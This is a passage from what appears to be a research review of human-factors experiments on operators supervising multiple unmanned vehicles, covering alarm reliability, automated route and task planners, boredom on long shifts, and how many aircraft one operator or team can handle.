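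Other results suggest that people can make good use of the time automation frees. Ruff and Calhoun think image analysis improved in their first experiment on matched levels because high automation saved time on other tasks. In Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser's experiment, operators also performed better with constant automation than with manual work, and MAUVE's scores suggest the same.

But more automation doesn't always save operators time. In the first test of ALOA, with one and three aircraft, routing took longer at the high level of automation than at lower ones because people were checking an imperfect aid. The software chose a route without showing why, and working out the reasons afterwards was slower than taking part in the decision. MIIIRO's operators did something similar when they would not let the time limit expire. Showing why the software chose a route can reduce this delay,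 and may help more than raising the level of automation further.

People who stop checking may not be ready when the software errs. In the later ALOA experiments, operators at the high level of automation missed a routing error after a run of correct suggestions. At the low level, where people did more of the routing themselves, the planner's reliability made less difference. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's results also support keeping the operator involved, as do the lower awareness ratings in RoboFlag when plays were available. The RoboFlag ratings are the weakest evidence, because people who direct robots by hand may feel better informed without being so.

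An experiment on switching between aircraft gives a more practical argument for partial automation. When an operator moved from one aircraft's camera to another's, the display either jumped straight to the new picture or rose to a view from above and then descended to the new scene. The slower transition helped people decide where to point the camera, even though it delayed the new picture by several seconds. It seemed to work best when people could look around from above and choose when to descend. But the fully automatic version gave them only two seconds to look around, and Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer pause might have worked as well.

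Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. MAUVE automated firing, a routine action with a tight deadline, while ALOA automated routing, a judgment that operators then had to reconstruct. This favours high automation where the software is accurate and delay is harmful, and asking for the operator's consent where an error is serious and there is time to ask. That policy would set different levels of automation for different tasks, though, and in ALOA mixed levels made operators slower. Participants in these experiments worked for hours at most, so it is unknown how much mixed levels would slow them after weeks of practice.

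## The Illinois experiments: noticing failures when alarms are unreliable

An alarm is much simpler automation than a route planner. It monitors a few readings, makes a noise when one looks wrong, and leaves the response to the operator. It also addresses the biggest source of delay in MAUVE, where aircraft waited because nobody had noticed a problem. In the early 2000s, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon at the University of Illinois ran Army-funded experiments on how well pilots notice a failing aircraft with and without an alarm, which in the later experiments was often wrong.

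The Army's Hunter and Shadow drones each had a crew of four, including one person to fly and another to work the camera. The Army wanted one person to do both jobs, and then to control several aircraft. The Illinois pilots therefore had more to do than MAUVE's operators, who never steered.

### One pilot at two workstations

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) is the full account of an experiment that the three published as a journal article in 2005. Thirty-six student pilots flew one mission with a single simulated aircraft and another with two. The number of pilots is 24 in the report's abstract, but the report's statistics fit 36. Each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. The monitor showed a camera picture, a map, a box for instructions and four gauges.

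A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes each, and every leg involved three jobs:

- **Reaching the command target.** The pilot read the coordinates, steered there by twisting the joystick, circled the building and zoomed in. The pilot then answered a question, such as how many tanks stood beside the building and on which side.
- **Finding a bunker.** One camouflaged bunker lay somewhere along each leg, and it was hard to see without looking straight at it.
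- **Watching the gauges.** A white bar drifted up and down in each gauge. On some legs, one bar slid into a red zone and stayed there for about 30 seconds. A pilot who noticed pressed a button, then entered which gauge had failed and where the aircraft was.

Speed and altitude were fixed and the aircraft held its heading, so steering was fairly easy. A third of the pilots worked without aids. Another third heard a voice read the instructions and an alarm sound for each gauge failure. The rest typed in the coordinates and left the flying to an autopilot. Each cell below gives the result with one aircraft, then with two.

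| Measure | No aid | Sounds | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57%, 40% | 45%, 28% | 92%, 79% |
| Gauge failures noticed | 85%, 73% | 92%, 98% | 93%, 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s, 10.9 s | 3.6 s, 3.9 s | 8.3 s, 11.2 s |
| Time to identify and report it | 11.4 s, 10.7 s | 9.4 s, 9.8 s | 11.8 s, 11.1 s |
| Time to report on a command target | 28.8 s, 29.1 s | 21.9 s, 26.9 s | 21.2 s, 25.6 s |

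Pilots did their main job almost as well with two aircraft as with one. They steered just as accurately, and their reports on command targets were not significantly slower or less accurate. But they found significantly fewer bunkers, a drop of 13 to 17 percentage points in every group. Without an alarm, they also took three or four seconds longer to notice a failed gauge. The alarm removed almost all of this delay. Pilots without aids also looked up their instructions more often, about 4.2 times a leg compared with 2.9 (assuming the 41.63 printed for two aircraft is a total for ten legs).

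The autopilot helped pilots find bunkers in two ways. Pilots who steered by hand strayed off course, so about 30 per cent of the bunkers never appeared on camera. Of the bunkers that did appear, pilots steering two aircraft by hand spotted only 52 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for pilots with the autopilot. Steering evidently took attention away from the camera picture.

### Whether a pilot can do two things at once

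Wickens and colleagues wanted to know which theory of attention could predict these drops in performance. If the mind handles one task at a time, a job on one aircraft must wait until the pilot finishes with the other. If the mind has a single pool of effort, the pilot can do both jobs at once until the effort runs out. Wickens had long argued for several pools, with separate ones for seeing and hearing, so that someone whose eyes are busy can still notice a sound.

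To test the single-pool theory, the researchers gave each task a demand score between 0 and 2 and added up the scores of the tasks that overlapped. Across the six combinations of aid and fleet size, these totals closely predicted the share of bunkers found (a correlation of 0.93) but hardly predicted the time to notice a failure (0.18). The totals leave out the difference between seeing and hearing, which mattered a great deal for noticing failures. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only six data points and on scores that the researchers chose themselves.

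The researchers also looked at cases in which both monitors presented a job at once. Pilots without aids took longer to do both jobs than they would have taken doing one after the other, apparently because they kept switching. The monitors were more than 30 degrees apart, so most switches meant turning their heads. With the alarm, pilots dealt with a failure on one monitor and a target on the other in less time than the two jobs would have taken separately. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

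In an earlier version of the experiment, pilots who were busy inspecting a target were often slow to respond to a clearly audible alarm. This hardly happened in the 2003 experiment, in which pilots competed for prizes of $10 and $5. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the earlier pilots had chosen to finish the inspection first. That is plausible, but they compared two experiments with different pilots. Offering the prizes to only half the pilots in a single experiment would have been a better test. If Wickens and colleagues are right, the good results with the alarm depend partly on motivation, which may be lower on an ordinary shift.

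### Compliance and reliance

The alarm in the 2003 experiment was always correct. Real sensors are noisy, so a designer has to decide how abnormal a reading must be before the alarm sounds. Lowering this threshold reduces missed faults but increases false alarms.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. A compliant pilot turns at once from the camera picture to the gauges. Reliance means assuming nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent, so a reliant pilot doesn't look at the gauges until it sounds. False alarms should reduce compliance, which makes pilots slower to deal with failures. Missed faults should reduce reliance, so pilots keep glancing at the gauges and do worse at their other tasks.

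Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied unreliable alarms in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, who each flew one simulated aircraft. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent) are relatively independent of each other.

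In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. The study had 39 student pilots in four groups. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm sounded falsely three times and missed one fault, while the fourth group's sounded falsely once and missed three faults. The researchers describe both imperfect alarms as 60 per cent reliable. They told the pilots which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

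| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed in quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time in quiet periods | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures noticed during an inspection | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time during an inspection | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alarm to first look at the gauges | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
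| Bunkers found in quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Even a poor alarm helped pilots respond sooner in quiet periods. But while inspecting a target, pilots with either imperfect alarm noticed far fewer failures than pilots with no alarm.

The eye movements help to explain why. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. Their full response took about 18 seconds longer, so they must also have spent about seven extra seconds checking that the gauge had really failed. Pilots who expected misses looked as promptly as anyone when the alarm sounded. But they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alarm did, and found the fewest bunkers, though the difference in bunkers was only marginally significant.

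These percentages are based on few events, because each pilot faced only ten failures, some of them in quiet periods. The reported statistics are also consistent with about 30 pilots rather than 39, which would mean seven or eight in each group. The size of the effects is therefore very uncertain, though the difference in how quickly pilots looked at the gauges is large and statistically significant.

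### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

One eye-tracking result didn't fit the idea that compliance and reliance are independent. Pilots with frequent false alarms looked at the gauges nearly as much as pilots with no alarm, even though they could safely have ignored the gauges while the alarm was silent, since it missed only one fault.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, followed this up with 32 students and many more alarm errors. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read because they had to judge whether its value was within a range that kept changing. Of the 80 scored trials, 40 included a failure. One group heard an alarm for all 40 failures and for 32 of the 40 healthy trials. Another group heard it for only eight of the failures and had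 no false alarms.

When the alarm was right, students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group with misses and 0.41 seconds with a perfect alarm. Before any alarm sounded, their average steering error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. Their error was significantly higher than that of the group with the perfect alarm, but not that of the group with misses. False alarms had therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses had damaged only reliance.

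Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than missed faults. A student who checks a healthy gauge knows at once that the alarm was wrong, whereas a missed fault may stay hidden until the end of the trial. People may then decide that the alarm is generally poor, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. Another possibility is that the false-alarm group heard more alarms, each of which interrupted the steering. An experiment that gave every group the same number of alarms could separate these explanations.

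According to Dixon and colleagues, Levinthal and Wickens (2005, 2006) found similar effects when operators had two or four aircraft and an imperfect aid. False alarms can therefore harm performance on other tasks when an operator has several aircraft, too. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the conflicting results on independence and suggests that they may reflect differences between people. Someone who switches attention easily may lose less by double-checking an alarm.

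### Why most alarms can be false

The Army chapter also cites a review in which Wickens and Dixon found that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no automation. This threshold, which is unrelated to the 70 per cent rule for utilisation, is convenient for designers but doesn't account for how rare faults are.

Suppose software checks each aircraft once a minute and a fault is present in 2 per cent of checks. The alarm catches 90 per cent of faults but also sounds on 10 per cent of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks there are 20 faults, and the alarm catches 18 of them. It also sounds on 98 of the 980 healthy checks, so only about 16 per cent of the 116 alarms are real. The table compares this sensitive setting with a stricter one.

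| Constructed example | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90% | 60% |
| Healthy checks with a false alarm | 10% | 1% |
| Alarms per 1,000 checks | 116 | 22 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 55% |
| Faults missed per 1,000 checks | 2 | 8 |
| Alarms per round of checks on eight aircraft | 0.93 | 0.17 |

With eight aircraft, the sensitive alarm sounds almost once per round, or about 56 times an hour. If the operator needs ten seconds to check each alarm, checking takes more than nine minutes of every hour, most of it spent on healthy aircraft. The strict alarm sounds only about ten times an hour, but it misses nearly four faults an hour, compared with one for the sensitive alarm.

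The sensitive alarm is correct on 90 per cent of checks, so it passes the 70 per cent test. Its silence is also very reliable, because a fault is present in only 2 of the 884 silent checks. A sensible operator would trust the silence and be sceptical when the alarm sounds, but the students in the false-alarm group became wary of both.

Operators whose alarms are right only 15 per cent of the time would have much better reason to ignore them than the participants in these experiments did. In the eye-tracking study, at least two-thirds of the alarms were real even in the group where most of the system's errors were false alarms, and those pilots still took 16 seconds to look. In the study with the drifting ball, 40 of the 72 alarms were real.

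An alarm could also indicate how likely a fault is, so the operator knows which alarms to check first. In *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009) had 100 students fly a simple drone simulation with an aid for deciding when to release weapons. The students made the most accurate decisions with this kind of alarm. In the constructed example, it would let an operator in the middle of a camera task put off checking the least likely faults without ignoring the most likely ones.

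### Robots that report their own faults

In experiments by Chien, Lewis and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, the robots detect their own faults and join a queue for the operator's help. The operator doesn't have to search the whole fleet for a stuck robot, but a robot can still wait a long time in the queue.

If the operator must take requests in order of arrival, a robot that needs five seconds of help may have to wait behind one that needs a minute. An operator who can see both requests can do the short job first, and can also put off a robot that keeps raising false alarms. This may be why operators in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* did worse with a display that showed only one request at a time.

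False requests would make a strict queue much worse. At the rates in the constructed example, the operator would have to clear five or six false requests for every real one. At ten seconds each, this would add nearly a minute of work for each robot that needs help.

A robot also can't report a fault that its own sensors don't detect. If it has the wrong position on its map, it may continue in the wrong place without detecting the error, and a drone that disappears from the network can't report anything. The operator still has to watch for such failures, so it is unwise to rely completely on the robots' reports.

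### What happens after the alarm

Once operators notice a fault, they may need to diagnose the cause, take over the controls, or abandon the vehicle and give its work to another. They neglect the rest of the fleet while they do this. The Illinois experiments measured only part of this process.

The experiments measured noticing well, and the 2003 experiment also timed what pilots did next. They took about 9 to 12 seconds to enter the failed gauge and the aircraft's position, whether they had one aircraft or two. The researchers call this "correction" time, but the task involved little diagnosis, because the red zone already showed which gauge had failed. Pilots never had to find out why it had failed, fly a damaged aircraft home or decide that an aircraft was lost.

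The experiments measured neglect of the other aircraft indirectly, by the bunkers that pilots overlooked and the extra time pilots took when two jobs coincided. These measures probably understate the problem, because an unattended aircraft held its course at a safe altitude and a failure took about 20 seconds to notice and report. If bringing home a damaged aircraft took ten minutes, the others might go unattended for most of that time, far longer than RESCU's robots usually did.

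### Failures every few minutes

The failures in these experiments were also frequent. Each pilot in the eye-tracking study had ten in nine legs, and the students with the drifting ball had an average of one a minute. People look more often at a gauge that they expect to fail, so these detection rates are probably higher than they would be if failures were rare. The eye-tracking simulator also encouraged pilots to keep looking. If they overlooked a failure, the screen flashed red after 30 seconds and a loud alarm identified what they had missed, a reminder they would not get with a real fault. Similarly, ALOA's operators missed an imperfect route planner's error after a run of correct suggestions.

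Wickens and colleagues defend the frequent failures with interviews in which experts on the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones indicated that such faults could plausibly be common. This defence is reasonable for those aircraft but doesn't apply to more dependable ones. Frequent failures also let researchers compare alarms without keeping each pilot in the simulator for weeks, and the comparison may hold even if the detection rates are too high.

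Rarer faults would probably change the comparison too. If only 0.2 per cent of checks in the constructed example contained a fault, fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real, even with the same alarm system, and an operator would have even less reason to respond. The experiments may therefore overstate how well people notice failures and understate how much false alarms discourage them from responding.

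Long periods without failures may also affect attention. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied people supervising several simulated drones under low-workload, tiring conditions. Their dependence on the automation for one task declined over time, so boredom doesn't always make people rely more on it. Those who reported high distress did worse when the task was more demanding. Wohleber warns that declining vigilance may be a problem in real surveillance missions. An Illinois mission lasted about an hour, long enough for attention to slip, but its pilots nearly always had a target to look for or a course to steer.

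## OPS-USERS: automated planners and long quiet shifts

Cummings's laboratory at MIT worked with the company Aurora Flight Sciences to build OPS-USERS, a simulator in which the vehicles handle nearly everything themselves, so that researchers can study operators with very little to do. The name stands for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where a UxV is an uninhabited vehicle of any type.

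*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) describes OPS-USERS most fully. One operator supervises a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The first three search for moving targets. When they find one, the operator classifies it as hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority. The vehicles then revisit hostile and unknown targets from time to time to avoid losing them, and the armed aircraft destroys the hostile ones once the operator approves. The vehicles refuel without help. They can't be shot down, and the planner assumes they always work properly, so these experiments provide no evidence about broken vehicles.

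### One planning cycle

The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles decide which of them does each task. For example, an operator who suspects that a target is hiding in a corner of the map that no vehicle has visited can add a search of that corner to the plan.

1. The operator right-clicks on the corner to create a search task, and sets its priority and the time by which a vehicle should get there.
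2. Software at the ground station looks for a better plan. When it finds one that it scores at least 10 per cent higher than the current plan, a "replan" button turns green and flashes.
3. The operator presses the button and sees three shapes, which represent the current schedule, the proposed schedule and a working copy. A shape with more colour in it covers more ground and more tasks. If the proposal omits the corner, the operator can drag that task into the working copy. The task pops out again if the vehicles lack the time or fuel for it, and adding it may push out another task.
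4. The operator accepts one of the new schedules or keeps the current one. The software sends the approved tasks to the vehicles.
5. Each vehicle bids for the tasks it wants. Its bid is the amount by which a task would raise the score of its own plan. If searching the corner would add 8 points to the helicopter's plan and 5 to the boat's, the helicopter gets the task. The vehicles repeat the bidding until no two of them claim the same task, which takes less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks.
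6. The helicopter takes the quickest route if it is short of time. Otherwise it searches on the way, along the path most likely to reveal new targets.

For the last step, the vehicles keep a map divided into cells, each with a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle looks at part of a cell, the probability changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × (1 − fraction of the cell seen)

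If a cell has a 20 per cent chance of containing a target, that chance drops to 5 per cent once a vehicle has seen three-quarters of the cell. The probabilities also spread to neighbouring cells over time, because the targets move. The time needed to compute the best path grows exponentially with the path's length, so the vehicles plan only four turning points ahead. They may keep searching nearby cells and never reach a promising area far away, so the operator's search tasks are useful.

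MAUVE's operators rerouted each aircraft separately and had to know where each one was going. In OPS-USERS, the operator's workload depends mostly on how many targets and schedules there are to review, so a fifth vehicle would add little work unless it found more targets. The fan-out equation hardly applies, because no vehicle has its own interaction time and the vehicles are not independent. The vehicles can keep working, and even swap tasks, if they lose contact with the operator. But new tasks need the operator's consent, so these tasks wait until the operator next accepts a schedule.

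### How often to prompt the operator

OPS-USERS can produce a slightly better plan about every ten seconds. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied how often the operator should have to look at a new plan. They held back the new plans and prompted people with a sound and the green button every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each of 31 people did a ten-minute session at each interval. Rapid replanning could cause a high workload and worsen the whole system's performance.

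Only nine of the 31 people consistently opened the schedules when prompted. The others ignored some or all of the prompts and replanned when they saw fit. The nine performed significantly better, though they still changed about 30 per cent of the schedules they were offered. People who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly also gave themselves more work.

Following the prompts may not have caused the better results. The nine played video games more than average and none had military experience, while participants with military experience tended to dislike uninhabited vehicles. Perhaps people who were good at this kind of task also cooperated with the planner. Opening the schedules automatically for half the participants would have been a better test.

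Cummings, How and colleagues then compared the nine with the planner on its own. They had one person run 27 sessions, accepting every proposed schedule immediately and never creating a search task.

| Measure | What the nine operators added |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant gain at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
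| Time targets were tracked | No measurable gain (the planner managed 79–99%) |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant gain |

These gains show what a good operator can add, because the researchers left out the 22 people who had done worse. The gains also can't be credited to editing the schedules alone, because the nine created search tasks and the obedient operator did not. That difference may have mattered more than the editing.

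Operators added less to the area searched at the 120-second interval because the planner covered more ground by itself. Cummings, How and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles search when they have no other task, which leaves more time for searching when new tracking tasks have to wait two minutes for approval. A longer interval may therefore increase the area searched by delaying tracking.

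In a later experiment, operators could choose the interval between prompts. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that ran from 1 to 360 seconds and a switch to turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, one with the dial initially set to 30 seconds, one to 45 and one to 120. People used the dial in 62 per cent of sessions but tended to stay near the starting value. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds for sessions that started at 30, 45 for those that started at 45, and 93 for those that started at 120.

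Operators found the fewest targets when the interval started at 30 seconds and destroyed the most hostile ones when it started at 45. The starting interval made no significant difference to how often they replanned or how busy they were. The extra sounds and flashes at 30 seconds may have distracted operators even when they didn't respond. Each session also used a different scenario, and a harder one at 30 seconds would produce the same pattern. The dial did not improve performance overall, but it may have helped operators keep their workload steady, which had depended on the interval in the earlier experiment.

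### Lowering trust in the planner

The planner frustrated about 35 per cent of the people in the first experiment. Others may have trusted it too much, which would also be a problem if operators help mainly by overruling it occasionally. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) built a computer model in which trust, workload, the operator's interventions and the system's performance affect one another over time. He used it to look for changes in design or training that might help, such as priming, or shaping people's expectations before they start.

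*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) describes the experiment, in which three groups received different levels of trust priming before their missions. According to Clare's thesis, frequent video game players were more likely to overtrust the planner. Among these players, the system performed 10 per cent better with those primed for lower trust than with those primed for higher trust. The model had accurately predicted the effects of priming.

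The 10 per cent is the difference between two primed groups, so it could come from harm caused by raising trust as well as from the benefit of lowering it. It also applies only to gamers. Operators who already ignore the planner would presumably do worse if they trusted it even less. A trainer would therefore need to know how much each person trusts the planner before trying to change that trust.

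### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Most people in the prompting experiments could not go two minutes without using the planner. Even the nine who followed the prompts replanned more often than necessary at the 120-second interval, and 21 of the 29 people with a dial changed the setting when it started at 120 seconds. These results led the laboratory to study much longer and quieter sessions. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes in detail an experiment later published as an article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013).

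Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their usual speed, so crossing the map took almost an hour. The four-hour mission had only four targets, and the software made one more of them possible to find each hour. The planner prompted people every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, each with a separate mission. Because of software failures, only 30 of them, aged 19 to 32, provided usable data. They had snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access, and they knew a camera was recording them. Each received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

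The required work took an average of 1.9 per cent of the session, or about four and a half minutes, but people spent 11.4 per cent, or 27 minutes, working with the display. They replanned without a prompt, created extra search tasks and edited targets they had already classified. The three groups were about equally busy, although the 10-minute group had more required work.

People kept busier by this extra work tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets for less of the time. Hart's explanation is that each intervention interrupted the planner's own scheduling.

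Hart and her colleagues used the recordings to sort each person's time into three states. Directed attention meant watching or using the display and doing nothing else. Divided attention meant keeping an eye on the display while eating, stretching or chatting. Distraction meant not looking at it. On average, people spent 34 per cent of the time directed, 22 per cent divided and 44 per cent distracted, mostly by reading, the internet, homework and their phones. The camera couldn't detect daydreaming, so the 34 per cent probably overstates how much attention the mission received.

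Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. This is the study's firmest result because it compares each person with themselves earlier in the session. The published article also reports that reaction times to prompts generally decreased. If people responded faster while watching less, practice is a likely reason.

The winner, a 19-year-old student who didn't play video games, spent 75 per cent of the session in directed attention and 12 per cent distracted. The runner-up, who scored almost as well, spent about two hours in a political argument with a woman in the room. During the argument, he turned back to his display about 42 times an hour. She broke off whenever he did, but she turned to a project on her laptop and neglected her mission.

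The data don't support MIT News's report that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction. Hart did not assign anyone to be distracted, and the best performer was distracted much less than most participants. The eight best performers were distracted for 41 per cent of the session, compared with 44 per cent for all participants. Participants with more directed attention tended to score better, though the correlation was modest (0.37) and just short of statistical significance. The second-best performer's case does suggest that frequent short checks can be enough when the vehicles are slow and there are few targets.

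Gamers were worse than other participants at destroying hostile targets in this experiment, although gaming experience was associated with better performance in the ten-minute sessions. Only ten of the 30 participants were gamers, so the result is tentative. If it is right, a short simulator test could select the wrong people for long shifts.

### Why removing work creates a second limit

Designers let one operator supervise more vehicles by making each vehicle need less attention. If each vehicle needed the operator for 20 seconds an hour, one person could supervise 126 of them under the 70 per cent rule. With only four, the operator would be busy for 80 seconds an hour and would have little reason to be watching the screen when a request arrived. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) quotes an interview in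 which a Predator drone pilot described 90 per cent of the job as "sheer boredom".

A designer could add vehicles to keep the operator occupied. Twenty would require nearly seven minutes of work per hour, about as much as Hart's participants chose to do. But if bad weather makes all 20 need help within the same five minutes, the operator has nearly seven minutes of work to do in that time. Four vehicles would need only 80 seconds. A fleet large enough to keep the operator alert on a quiet day can therefore be too large to handle in an emergency. As automation removes more of the routine work, such emergencies will make up a larger share of what remains.

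Cummings told MIT News that quiet periods also make it harder for operators to act quickly in the rare emergencies when they are needed. Hart's experiment had no sudden emergency of this kind, so it did not test that claim directly.

### How far the boredom result carries

Nehme's simulation had predicted that awareness suffers when an operator has too little to do. Hart concluded that performance does not necessarily fall at low workload, but her experiment couldn't settle the question because people made work for themselves and all three groups were equally busy. Compared with the ten-minute sessions, her quiet missions produced both the best and the worst scores. But the two kinds of session differed in length, speed and number of targets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of boredom. With at most two hostile targets to destroy, missing one could also change a person's score a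 great deal.

The 44 per cent figure depends on the setting too. Hart deliberately supplied the distractions. The three people in each room also influenced one another, so the 30 sessions are not fully independent. An employer who banned phones would presumably get a different figure, though not necessarily more attentive operators. A single four-hour session can't show how people behave on their fiftieth shift, particularly if real shifts last eight to twelve hours.

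Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran a second four-hour experiment on the same simulator in the same laboratory. Nine MIT students each did two sessions, one with chimes to draw their attention back to the display and one without.

| Average per session | Hart | Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 9 |
| Required work | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Work actually done | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Directed attention | 34% | 64% |
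| Distracted | 44% | 12% |

The finding that people make work for themselves held up well, but the amount of distraction did not. The nine students scored low on a questionnaire that measures how easily people get bored, which may partly explain this. They were also less attentive in their second session, when the job was no longer new, so 64 per cent may be too optimistic for regular work.

The chimes followed a rising and falling pattern meant to imitate the runner-up's habit of switching back and forth. They made no significant difference to performance or attention overall, and some students found them confusing when they were already working. Only the most distracted student's attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without, but his own score was lower with them.

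## Experienced operators, teams and the ratios used in service

Students and cadets took part in many of the experiments so far, and they may manage fewer aircraft than professional operators. Porat and colleagues ran four studies in a simulated control room with only experienced military operators, and improved the display or added tools when the operators struggled.

### Fifteen aircraft to watch, three to use

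In the first study, five reservists with four to seven years' experience monitored the aircraft's health. Each began with five aircraft and a paper checklist. The screen showed one aircraft at a time, and the operator compared 13 readings with their permitted ranges, which varied by stage of flight. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, so a full round took about 25 minutes. Operators needed 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. They were exhausted within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

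The same five people then tried a series of better displays, at least a month apart.

| Display | Aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading marked as normal, warning or fault, with all aircraft on screen | 5, then 10 | Two minutes to check an aircraft; about five seconds to notice a fault |
| Readings combined into four groups | 10 to 20 | Similar, but operators felt they were losing control at the 17th aircraft |
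| One icon per aircraft on the map, and an alert for leaving the route | 10 to 20 | Operators managed 15 to 17, and noticed a wrong route in five seconds instead of three minutes |
| Graphs of each reading over time | 10 to 20 | Operators found the source of nearly every fault within five minutes, but managed only 10 aircraft |

Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently. The number was lower with the graphs because operators used them to investigate faults, which left less time for the rest of the fleet. The limit of 15 therefore applies only to noticing faults. The figure comes from only five people, who had more practice each time they saw a new display.

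In the second study, ten operators used the aircraft's cameras for tasks that included following a marked vehicle through a city where buildings sometimes hid it. Operators kept the camera locked on the vehicle 31 per cent of the time with one aircraft and 42 per cent with two linked aircraft. In the linked pair, the operator steered one camera, and the other aircraft positioned itself to match. Many operators set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up, so the pair worked almost like a single, more capable aircraft.

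In the next task, operators used three aircraft to guard a building with several entrances, follow a suspicious vehicle and search a shoreline. Each session lasted four minutes and included eight events, no two at the same moment. Seven of the ten operators gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success. The published limit of three aircraft makes more sense given the third study, in which operators had extra tools and the cameras covered a single building.

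The two limits differ because software can do most of the health monitoring. Engineers know in advance which temperatures and pressures are normal, so a program can reduce a dozen readings to one coloured icon. In these studies, no program could pick out a suspicious vehicle, so a person had to look at every picture. An operator can check 15 icons in seconds, but an operator following a car on one screen misses what happens on the other two.

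### When a second operator helps

The third study compared teams with single operators who had the same number of aircraft. Everyone had to report vehicles entering and leaving a building, and follow suspicious ones. Some of the single operators, but none of the teams, had tools that let them link two aircraft or make a camera revisit a list of points.

| Measure | 2 aircraft, team of 2 | 2 aircraft, 1 operator | 2 aircraft, 1 operator with tools | 3 aircraft, team of 3 | 3 aircraft, 1 operator with tools |
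|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing vehicles missed | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Arriving vehicles missed | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to settle down | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two aircraft, the second operator added almost nothing except duplicate reports, and the teams found the work so calm that it was boring. With three aircraft, the team missed significantly fewer vehicles, even without the tools. But only eight operators took part in that comparison, enough for two separate teams of three, so one unusually good team could account for much of the difference.

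Neither single operators nor teams coped with four aircraft. Single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth picture. The teams talked constantly and kept reporting the same vehicles. Porat and colleagues later designed a display that shows each operator which aircraft has the best view of a target, so that a team can swap cameras with less discussion.

The researchers concluded that one operator does better when the camera views overlap, and a team does better when the views are unrelated. This is plausible, since a person watching two views of one street already knows that both show the same car. But the studies never varied the overlap alone. In practice, the researchers aim for two aircraft per operator, with a third when needed, or up to six if the operator only supervises and the areas are related.

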